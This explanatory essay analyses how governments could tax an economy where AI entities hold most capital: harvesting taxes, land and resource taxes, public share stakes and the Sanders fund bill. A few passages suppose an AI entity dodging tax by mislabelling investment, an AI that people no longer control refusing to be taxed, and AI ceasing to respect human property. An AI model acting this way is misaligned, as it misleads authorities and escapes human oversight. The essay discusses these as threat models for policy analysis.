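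The AI entity also has to choose between spending now and growing. Korinek and Lockwood assume that each doubling of its spending is worth the same to it, which is what logarithmic preferences mean. It then spends the same share of output whatever the tax rate. A tax makes reinvestment less rewarding, but it also leaves the entity poorer later, which gives it more reason to reinvest, and the two effects cancel out. The government can therefore treat growth before tax as fixed. If capital would grow by a factor of R each year without the tax, after the entity's own spending, then

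people's consumption = τ × R × this year's capital

next year's capital = (1 − τ) × R × this year's capital

People have logarithmic preferences too, and they value a proportional gain in consumption next year at β times the same gain this year. With β at 0.96, they discount the future by 4 percent a year.

A slightly higher tax raises people's consumption by the same proportion every year. It also slows growth, and that loss compounds, because capital is a little smaller next year, smaller again the year after, and so on. Added up over all future years and discounted, the compounding loss gets β ÷ (1 − β) times as much weight as the gain. At the best rate the two balance:

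1 ÷ τ = [β ÷ (1 − β)] × [1 ÷ (1 − τ)]

Solving this gives τ = 1 − β. When β is 0.96, the loss from slower growth has 24 times the weight of the gain, and the best rate is 4 percent. This rate does not depend on R. Faster growth makes waiting more productive, but it also makes people richer later, when they need the extra consumption less, and the two effects cancel.

Suppose the AI entity starts with capital of 1,000 and R is 1.2. It has 1,200 after its own spending, the tax takes 48, and 1,152 remains. The 4 percent rate isn't directly comparable to ordinary corporate tax rates because it applies to the whole stock of capital, and here it takes 24 percent of the year's gain of 200. If R were 1.02, the tax would take 40.8 from a gain of 20, and the capital would shrink.

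### A higher rate for less patient people

The 4 percent depends on logarithmic preferences. Korinek and Lockwood also give a more general formula:

τ = 1 − β^σ × R^(σ−1)

Here σ measures how willing people are to let consumption vary from year to year. At σ = 1 the formula again gives 1 − β, which is 4 percent when β is 0.96. Korinek and Lockwood consider values of σ below 1 more realistic. With σ at 0.5, the same β and R at 1.2, the best rate rises to about 11 percent, because people who expect to be much richer in 20 years see less reason to give up consumption now.

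| Years after the tax starts | People's consumption at 4 percent | People's consumption at 11 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 132 |
| 10 | 198 | 255 |
| 14 | 348 | 332 |
| 30 | 3,348 | 950 |

Capital grows by 15.2 percent a year under the lower rate and 6.8 percent under the higher one. From year 14, people consume more each year under the lower rate, but their total consumption since the start doesn't catch up until year 20. Many older people would die before then. The model leaves out this conflict between older and younger people because it has a single representative person who lives forever.

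At the higher rate, the tax is 132 on the first year's gain of 200, or 66 percent. Changing one uncertain number, σ, therefore nearly triples the tax. The model is more useful for showing what the choice depends on than for setting a rate.

### What the model leaves out

The AI entity in the model can't move its capital to another country, but Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to make capital more mobile than it is now. Factories that need no workers can go almost anywhere, perhaps including international waters and space. Fast growth also speeds up the move, because owners can leave their old machines where they are and put all their new investment elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the other country will have twice as much of the investor's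 capital as the first after about a decade. At 20 percent, this would take a little over two years. If only one country charged an 11 percent tax, it could lose most of its tax base well before year 14.

Growth may not continue at a constant rate either. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel in the economics newsletter Economic Forces, points out that rapid progress makes last year's hardware obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, each new machine has to earn 33 percent a year. Capital can grow without limit only if new machines keep earning that much however many already exist. If land or energy runs short, growth eventually stops, and the calculation behind the 4 percent no longer applies.

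Korinek and Lockwood also give no weight to the AI entity's welfare. If the government valued it as much as people's welfare, and discounted both at the same rate, the best tax in the model would fall from 4 to about 2 percent. This is because slower growth would hurt both people and the entity, but only people would gain from the tax. If the entity instead represents a few rich owners, the model ignores their welfare, and counting it equally would lower the tax by the same amount.

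The model assumes that the AI entity can't avoid the tax. But the entity's spending on its own goals is exempt, so it could try to avoid the tax by describing new chips as that kind of spending instead of investment. Korinek and Lockwood say that a government should tax the entity's spending on its own goals if it can.

### Whether an AI would pay

The economist Matthew Weinzierl doubts that the tax would mean much if people had lost control of AI. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl 2025), his comment on a draft of their paper, divides the later stage they describe into two scenarios.

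In the scenario where people still control the AI, Weinzierl is less worried than Korinek and Lockwood about taxing capital, because output would be so abundant that discouraging some investment would matter little. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and company profits, although standard theory advises against much of this. Weinzierl thinks they do so partly because taxing the owners of capital makes the political and economic system more legitimate, and that this benefit would be larger if AI had made some owners enormously rich. This is a good argument for having the tax, but it doesn't help a government choose between 4 and 11 percent.

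In the other scenario, people aren't in charge, and Weinzierl asks why the AI would "allow" anyone to tax it. Korinek and Lockwood's model contains no answer. A tax authority can collect from a company because courts can freeze its accounts and seize its property. It could collect from an autonomous AI in the same way, as long as people controlled the data centres, the power supply and the legal system that protected the AI's property. Growiec and colleagues describe an intermediate case in which AI systems respect people's property and the human and AI economies grow side by side, though the human share of the total shrinks. They write that if the AI stopped respecting human property, it would decide people's incomes, and tax policy would be irrelevant.

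A government that wanted the harvest would therefore need to set up the tax while it could still enforce it.

### The dispute over taxing the normal return

A harvesting tax falls on the normal return to capital as well as on rent. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing the normal return while people still do most of the consuming. Suppose someone saves 100 for 30 years at 5 percent. They end up with 432 if the return is untaxed, or 302 if each year's return is taxed at 25 percent. The tax reduces what they can consume after 30 years by 30 percent but takes nothing from what they consume today. A consumption tax at a constant rate takes the same share in both years.

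Korinek and Lockwood prove that a government in their model can replace a tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax and make some people better off without harming anyone. The proof assumes, among other things, that people can borrow freely. They allow that some tax on the normal return is worthwhile if wealth is very unequal and evasion or do-it-yourself work limits how high the consumption tax can go.

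The newsletter Economic Forces objects for a different reason, that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers insist on 5 percent after tax, a 25 percent tax means that a machine has to earn about 6.7 percent before tax. Companies stop buying machines that would earn less, so workers have less equipment and wages fall. A worldwide tax would prevent owners from moving capital abroad, but they could still save less. The newsletter's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) adds that computing may benefit people who don't pay for it, in which case the right policy could be a subsidy, although it doubts that governments know enough to design one.

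The argument about wages is persuasive for the years of transition, when most people still work. It is weak in the economy that the harvesting model describes, where hardly any wages are left to fall. The drawback of the tax there is slower growth, which is already factored into the 4 percent.

Trammell and Patel want a high, progressive tax on capital even though it would discourage saving. They expect this to do more harm than it does today, because growth would come mainly from building more machines, and less saving would slow it permanently. But once capital earns nearly all income, they see almost no other way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. People seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would.

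### Whether VAT catches the profit later

Trammell and Patel also give the best reason to think none of this is needed for revenue: "every dollar invested will eventually be consumed". If so, reinvestment only postpones VAT.

Collecting VAT later doesn't necessarily cost the government money. Suppose M's owners live in a country with a 20 percent VAT and have 600 to spend. If they spend it now, 100 of it is VAT. If they invest it at 5 percent for ten years and then spend it, they have 977, of which 163 is VAT. A government that can borrow at 5 percent could borrow 100 today and use that later VAT to repay the 163 it would owe.

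However, the delay could be much longer than ten years. Trammell and Patel expect more and more wealth to belong to the most patient owners, family trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly, and charitable foundations. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but one that spent only this minimum and earned 20 percent a year would still grow by about 14 percent a year. Lenders would not wait indefinitely to be repaid from VAT on spending that has no set date.

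Owners could also delay spending until a government cuts VAT, as Trammell and Patel warn, or move to a country without VAT. If M's owners live in country B and do all their spending there, all the VAT goes to B, however long A waits.

Trammell and Patel's suggestions include a minimum spending rule for rich individuals, like the one for foundations. It would bring consumption forward to a time when the government could tax it. But owners might satisfy the rule with spending that is really investment, such as research.

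A consumption tax can therefore handle reinvested profit when the owners are people who live in the country and will spend the money within a few decades. The case for a tax on capital is much stronger if the money stays in trusts for centuries. If an AI system holds the capital for its own purposes, it's possible that no person will ever spend it.

### How corporate tax could collect the levy

Korinek and Lockwood suggest building the harvesting tax on the corporate income tax, which already applies to legal entities that aren't people. But companies can deduct both equipment costs and interest. Together these deductions remove most of the tax on the normal return, so a harvesting tax would have to restore it.

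Suppose a company borrows 100 at 5 percent to buy the machine from the earlier cash-flow example. The machine brings in 105 over a year and then wears out. The corporate tax rate is again 25 percent.

| Rules for the company | Tax saved at purchase | Tax a year later | Net tax after a year, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deducts the machine immediately, and the interest | 25 | 25 | −1.25 |
| Deducts the machine immediately, but not the interest | 25 | 26.25 | 0 |
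| Deducts the machine as it wears out, and the interest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deducts the machine as it wears out, but not the interest | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Under the most generous rules, a company can deduct the machine's price immediately and also deduct interest. The government then subsidises the purchase, because the company has the use of 25 for a year. Removing only one of these advantages ends the subsidy but collects no tax. To collect a quarter of the 5 return, the government has to spread the deduction for the machine over its life and also refuse the deduction for interest.

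Immediate deduction is an even bigger problem for an entity that reinvests everything. In the harvesting example, the AI entity gains 200 a year on capital of 1,000. If it spends the 200 on new equipment and deducts it all, its taxable profit is zero, and it can repeat this every year as it grows. A cash-flow tax works well for rent, but it lets the entity put off payment in the same way.

With both deductions fixed, a profit tax of 24 percent would raise the same 48 as the 4 percent levy in the example. In a year without profit, the tax would raise nothing, but a levy on the whole stock would still be due. A government could add a minimum tax based on a company's assets, but it would have to value trained models. Companies often deduct the cost of training as they go, so a model worth billions may hardly appear in the accounts. Taxing hardware would avoid that valuation, and public ownership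 of shares in AI companies could bring in part of the growth without a levy.

These changes would be harmful if they came too early, because applying them to every company now would raise the cost of ordinary factories and shops whose output people consume. The government could limit them to companies above a certain size that pay out very little to people and sell very little for human use, though companies would restructure to avoid any such test.

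Countries would also need a new way to share the tax revenue. A formula that allocates profit according to sales to households does not work when households buy almost nothing from the AI entity. Allocating it by population would favour populous countries with few data centres, while allocating it by the location of the machines would favour the countries that host them. The host countries would have the stronger bargaining position because they can seize the machines.

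### Signs that an economy is entering this case

The clearest evidence would be a long fall in people's consumption relative to output. The United States shows no such fall so far. Output grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). Consumer spending grew slightly faster, at 3.8 percent, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, Associated Press, 2026).

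Investment grew much faster than either, with Wiseman giving annual rates of 12.7 percent for business investment and 37.4 percent for information processing equipment. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) attributes nearly all the growth in investment to AI, and the growth in consumption to gains on shares. If Baker is right about the shares, people are already spending some of their AI wealth, and a consumption tax would reach that spending. But Baker also finds that AI is taking builders and other resources away from other kinds of investment. Spending on structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the quarter.

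An investment boom isn't enough to show that people will consume little of the output, because the new equipment may soon be making things they buy. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose about 30 percent of their value a year, which leaves less than a fifth after five years. Most of the equipment that companies bought in 2026 should therefore reach the end of its useful life by the early 2030s. If investment is still rising and consumption still falling as shares of output by then, it will be harder to argue that the benefits to consumers are merely delayed.

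*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) offers a test of whether automation still needs funding from people's wages. It defines "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from capital and AI income alone can pay for further automation. In an economy that produces 100 a year and needs 25 of investment to continue automating, breakaway occurs when those savings reach 25.

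| Source of income | Share saved | Income before | Savings before | Income after | Savings after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 10% | 50 | 5 | 38 | 3.8 |
| Physical capital | 40% | 35 | 14 | 35 | 14 |
| AI | 60% | 15 | 9 | 25 | 15 |

Capital and AI together save 23 at first, so automation still needs 2 from workers' savings. After AI takes over more of the work, capital and AI save 29 and automation no longer needs workers' savings, even though total output falls from 100 to 98. This matches one of Edhan and Hellman's main results, that moving income from workers to AI can bring breakaway closer even when it lowers output. They add that breakaway lasts only if each further step of automation generates enough extra savings to fund that step.

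Breakaway would be a warning, but it wouldn't show that VAT was failing, because the owners of capital and AI in the table still have 31 left to consume after it happens. Statisticians would also need to separate income earned by AI from other capital income, which national accounts don't do now.

A tax office could use company accounts to check whether that money reaches people. It could compare what AI companies pay out in wages, dividends and share buybacks with what they reinvest, and trace whether their business customers eventually sell to households. If payouts kept shrinking relative to profits, AI companies sold more and more to each other, and land and electricity became more expensive relative to household incomes, the economy would probably be moving into the case where a consumption tax isn't enough.

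## Raising revenue from land, natural resources and public shares

A levy on AI capital is hard to collect if the owners can build their next data centre in another country. Land can't be moved, and a government can tax it without seeing any payments or knowing what one agent charged another. A government that owns shares in an AI company has a similar advantage, because it receives part of the company's total profit without having to work out how much was earned in each country.

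### Why a land tax doesn't reduce the amount of land

Suppose a plot of land in country A rents for 50 a year. Investors who want a 5 percent return will pay 1,000 for it. A then introduces an annual tax of 5 percent of the land's value. The owner can't pass the tax on, because the tenant already pays as much as the site is worth to them and the tax doesn't make land scarcer. Instead, the plot's price falls to 500, because a buyer now needs the rent to equal 10 percent of the price, half for the tax and half for the return. The tax raises 25 a year, half the rent, and the tenant uses the plot as before.

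If R is the rent, r the return investors want and t the tax rate, the price is R ÷ (r + t) and the yearly tax is t × R ÷ (r + t).

| Annual tax on the land's value | Price of the plot | Tax per year | Share of the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 percent | 833 | 8.3 | 17% |
| 5 percent | 500 | 25 | 50% |
| 20 percent | 200 | 40 | 80% |

The people who own land when the government announces a land tax bear almost all of it, since later buyers pay a lower price. That makes a high rate politically dangerous. If a family had borrowed 800 to buy a plot for 1,000, a 5 percent tax would leave them owing more than the plot was worth.

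The tax passes all three tests. The amount due on the land under seller S's office stays the same when the household's supply chain gains agents, a transfer price changes, or a payment comes from a private wallet. If the owner is a shell company that nobody can trace, A can seize the plot.

Most property taxes also cover buildings, and owners can respond by building less. Korinek and Lockwood consider a government that can't tell fixed resources from machines and buildings and has to tax both at one rate. They find that the best rate is higher than it would be for machines and buildings alone, because the part of the tax that falls on fixed resources doesn't reduce their supply. They also show that a consumption tax already taxes income from land, because landowners pay it when they spend their rents.

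### What each resource could raise

| Resource | How governments set the charge | Is supply fixed? | Current revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Assessed value | Almost | All property taxes: about 1.7 percent of GDP in the average OECD country, just under 3 percent in the US |
| Radio spectrum | Auctions | Yes, but better equipment carries more data | US auctions: about $7 billion a year on average since 1994 |
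| Minerals | Royalties or a tax on profit | No, exploration finds more | US federal government: about $16 billion in fiscal 2024 |
| Grid connections | Fees, usually to cover costs | Only for some years | Little beyond costs |
| Unique datasets | No established method | Past records only | None |

Land is by far the largest of these sources. William Larson, then an economist at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, estimated that American land was worth about $23 trillion in 2009, or 1.6 times GDP. If a year's rent is 3 to 4 percent of the price, land earns roughly 5 to 6 percent of GDP, and a tax that took half of that rent would raise about 3 percent of GDP. Property taxes already take some of the rent. In the OBR's scenario for the UK, the shift from wages to profits costs nearly 4 percent of GDP, so a heavy land tax could cover much of a loss on that scale. But it could not replace income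 tax on employees' pay and social security contributions, which together raise about 14 percent of GDP in the average OECD country.

Valuers estimate a site's value from sales of empty plots nearby, or by subtracting the cost of replacing the building from the price of the property. Both methods are rough in city centres, where empty plots rarely sell. Denmark, which taxes land separately from buildings, suspended its assessments in 2013 after auditors found serious errors, and took about a decade to replace them.

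Spectrum is easier to value because phone companies bid for licences. An American auction raised $81 billion in 2021, but years can pass between large sales. Satellite orbits are also limited, but countries mostly claim them through an international filing system without paying.

Korinek and Lockwood mention rare earth deposits, which computer hardware depends on, but warn that investment can uncover more of them. Taxing every discovery heavily would discourage companies from looking. Norway avoids this by taxing oil profits at 78 percent but covering most of what companies spend on exploration that finds nothing.

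The supply of grid connections is fixed only in the short run. In PJM, the electricity market that includes Virginia, the price of reserve generating capacity rose more than ninefold between the auctions for 2024-25 and 2025-26, partly because of data centres. The increase was a windfall for existing power stations, but it also gave companies a reason to build more, and taxing all of it would have removed that incentive. A government could instead auction early places in the connection queue. If opening three years sooner would earn a data centre 20 million a year, its owner would pay up to 60 million for a place. This revenue would end once the grid could meet demand.

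A health service's old patient records may be impossible to recreate, but somebody has to keep collecting new ones. Patient records are also hard to price, because the owner can sell the same ones many times. Taking a stake in the company that uses the records avoids having to price them. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 2025 court settlement that gave the people harmed by Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, a 23 percent stake in it.

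### Whether AI makes land more valuable

In Korinek and Lockwood's model, fixed resources earn a constant share of output. If output triples, land rents triple too, and a land tax raises the same share of GDP as before. The land tax base would not erode, but the tax wouldn't replace the revenue lost from taxing wages either. Rents would have to rise sixfold for land's share to double from 5 to 10 percent while output tripled.

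That could happen if machines became plentiful and land remained hard to do without. There is little sign of it so far in the estimates that Growiec and colleagues cite, where natural resources' share of income has stayed fairly flat, below 5 percent. Data centres also use little land for the money they bring in. Loudoun County in Virginia collects a large part of its revenue from them, but most of that comes from a tax on the computers inside, which companies can put elsewhere.

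AI could also make some land cheaper. Companies that replace office staff with AI need fewer offices, and displaced workers can't pay as much for homes. In the example, people in A used to take home 520 of the household's purchase. If they find no other work, rents in A will probably fall, even though A has as much land as before. A land tax is therefore more vulnerable to a general fall in incomes than to avoidance, particularly in a country that imports its AI.

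Landowners may not be the people who gain from AI, either. If A can't raise its consumption tax any further, Korinek and Lockwood would raise the tax on fixed resources until people who own more of them no longer tend to be better off than people who own less. A retired homeowner with a valuable plot and a small pension would still struggle to pay unless A let her postpone the tax until she sold the house.

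### Paying a tax in new shares

Suppose an AI company worth 1,000 has 100 shares, each worth 10. The government requires it to issue another 100 and give them to a public fund, which then owns half the company. The company has as much cash as before, but each share is now worth 5, so the original owners have lost 500. To give the fund a fraction s of its shares, a company with N existing shares has to issue N × s ÷ (1 − s) new ones. A 20 percent stake here would take 25 new shares, and a 5 percent stake just over five.

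Bearer-Friend and Polcz, law professors at George Washington University and UC Davis, proposed a tax like this for companies that own generative AI. Each company would pay only once, because an annual tax would eventually give the government a controlling stake, which they don't want. The fund would keep the shares, vote with them, and borrow against them if it needed cash.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered two main ways to choose the shares. The parent company could issue the same mix of shares that investors already hold. This is simple, and private shareholders would share the fund's interest in protecting the shares' value, but the public would also acquire a stake in businesses unrelated to AI. Or each company could move its AI into a subsidiary and hand over shares in the subsidiary. They warn that companies could manipulate the value of this stake much more easily, because no outside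 investors would hold the same shares.

A tax on value that already exists can't discourage the work that created it. But companies that grew large enough later would also have to pay, so anyone founding an AI company would know that the government would take part of it if it grew that large. Korinek and Lockwood consider surprise taxes on existing capital impractical for a related reason, since investors fear that a government that has taken property once will do it again.

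### The Sanders bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 18 June. It would give a public fund half of every company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, computing infrastructure, data centres or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI business within 90 days. The American Action Forum points out that a company couldn't use existing shares to give the fund its stake.

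The rule on later share issues may be the most damaging. Under the Senate bill, a company that sells new shares or gives them to staff has to give the fund an equal number. Suppose the company in the example, with 100 shares in private hands and 100 in the fund, wants to raise 250 from new investors for a data centre. If the data centre is worth exactly what it costs, the company has to sell about 67 shares at 3.75 each and give the fund another 67. The original owners' shares fall in value from 500 to 375. They would break even only if the data centre were worth 500, twice its cost. Borrowing the 250 avoids the problem, so the bill would push companies towards debt.

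Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion, according to Cappelletti's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). The bill allows Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, report that the direct payments would be about $1,000 per American in the first year, which would use up the whole $350 billion payout. That $350 billion is about 6.5 percent of the $5.40 trillion the federal government collected in fiscal 2026.

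It isn't obvious where the cash would come from. Private shareholders receive the same dividend per share as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion, and several of them make losses. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* (Bearer-Friend and Polcz) suggests that the fund could regularly sell shares without losing influence. But if the fund sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years.

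The fund's purposes also conflict. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Under the bill, the fund's board members are to promote worker welfare and safety even when that costs shareholders money. TaxProf Blog's *How to Tax AI* quotes a New York Times column that raises the question of how the fund's managers should vote when the interests of investors and the public diverge. Those interests diverge over prices, for example. If AI company M cut its price so that the household paid 600 instead of 1,000, the household would gain 400 before VAT and M's shareholders would lose the same amount. A fund that owned half of every competitor would collect more if none of them cut prices, although the bill forbids the fund to coordinate the companies.

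Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. In August, BillTrack50 still listed one sponsor and no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee in June. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect that if the bill did pass, companies would argue in court that the tax takes private property without compensation.

### Voluntary stakes and windfall clauses

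OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their equity to the United States, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). If Sanders's estimate of the companies' value is right, that equity would be worth about $700 billion, and paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each American about $100 annually. President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, but Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) reported in June that no legal mechanism for them existed.

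Bearer-Friend and Polcz call such deals a form of corruption, because companies might give up shares in return for lighter regulation. The shares might also carry no voting rights, and a later government could return them. These are good reasons to put any deal into law. One advantage of a gift over the Sanders bill is that it needn't come with a charge on every later share issue.

A windfall clause is a promise to share profits only if they become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a commitment that AI companies could make early, while they still seemed unlikely to have to pay. Suppose a company promised 20 percent of any profit above 1 percent of world output. With world output at about $120 trillion, it would owe nothing until its profit passed $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any company earns now. Such a clause hardly discourages investment, but no government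 could budget for the money. A company could also keep its reported profit below the threshold by reinvesting heavily, whereas a shareholder would still benefit from the reinvestment through a higher share price.

### What Norway and Alaska did

Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per resident. The money came from taxes on oil and from the state's own stakes in oil fields. Norway invests it abroad in thousands of companies, and its governments aim to spend only about 3 percent of the fund a year, the return they expect after inflation. This protects the budget from a fall in the oil price. The Sanders fund would hold shares only in AI companies, so competition among them could wipe out much of its value.

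Korinek and Lockwood see public shares as insurance, because AI shares should gain value if wage tax revenue falls. This insurance works only if AI companies keep the gains from AI. If freely available models replace workers and drive AI prices down, wage tax revenue and the value of AI shares would both fall. A fund that also owned shares in the businesses using AI would be better protected. OpenAI's April 2026 proposal covers those businesses too.

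Alaska puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a fund and pays residents a yearly dividend. According to the Senate bill, the dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The amount depends on political decisions as well as oil income and investment returns. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend to help close a budget gap, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the veto. A payment like this is a weak substitute for a wage because it depends on a yearly vote.

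### Whether shares escape transfer pricing

Suppose S and M belong to the same parent company, which earns 650 on the household's purchase. The table shows the profit attributable to a 10 percent stake, before corporate tax.

| What the group does | 10 percent of S | 10 percent of the parent |
|---|---|---|
| S pays M 850 | 5 | 65 |
| S pays M 890 | 1 | 65 |
| S pays M 850, and M pays 550 to a new company that the founders own | 5 | 10 |

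Transfer pricing doesn't affect the fund's shares in the parent, because moving profit from S to M changes nothing for the parent's owners. The fund can still lose if the founders move profit out of the group, for example by developing the next model in a company of their own. Private shareholders would object too, and courts can stop the worst cases. But a court would find it harder to act if the founders resigned and started a competitor with a better model.

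Country A would gain little from demanding shares in S, and it has no power over a parent in another country. The United States is in a much better position because many AI companies have their parent there. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that new shares in an American parent would dilute foreign investors as well as American ones and would cover the group's foreign business. Critics quoted by The Center Square think the Sanders bill would drive AI companies abroad. The bill would keep treating a company as American if its old shareholders still owned more than half of it after the move, but it makes an exception for companies with substantial business in their new country. It also wouldn't stop people from founding new companies in other countries.

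A could buy shares in the parent, as Norway does. To recover the 282.5 it lost, A would need about 43 percent of the group's profit. If investors valued the group at 20 times its profit, that stake would cost 5,650. Borrowing the money at 5 percent would cost 282.5 a year in interest, which equals A's share of the profit. Buying shares at a fair price can insure A against AI's success, but it doesn't replace the lost revenue unless the shares do better than investors expect.

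### When a government no longer needs its citizens' work

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues raise a political objection to these ways of raising revenue. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need those citizens' work, taxes and military service. Rulers funded by oil can pay for an army and a police force without much cooperation from the public, and a government funded by AI income might be in the same position.

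Political scientists disagree about how far oil has had this effect. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo then followed countries over many decades and found that oil income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that the harm appears only from the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, the danger comes from the government receiving the money directly, and a public AI fund is meant to give it money in that way.

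Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its fund pays for only about a quarter of the budget, so the government still depends on taxes from people who work. Its experience is therefore reassuring for a country where AI has replaced some jobs, but a poor guide to one where AI does most of the work, including that of soldiers and officials.

The objection also applies to a compute tax, a tax on AI profits or any other tax that doesn't depend on people working. A government that refused all of these would have no money to support displaced workers, who would then depend on the companies instead. Who controls the income matters more. RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new forms of ownership, warns that payments from AI profits last only as long as politicians support them, and describes an alternative in which the people whose data trained a model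 own equity in it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also considered giving shares directly to the public. They noted that millions of small shareholders would have little say in how the companies behave, and gaining that say was one of their main reasons for wanting the tax. But a government would find it harder to take back shares that people already owned than to cut a yearly payment, especially if it gave out the shares while it still needed those people's work.
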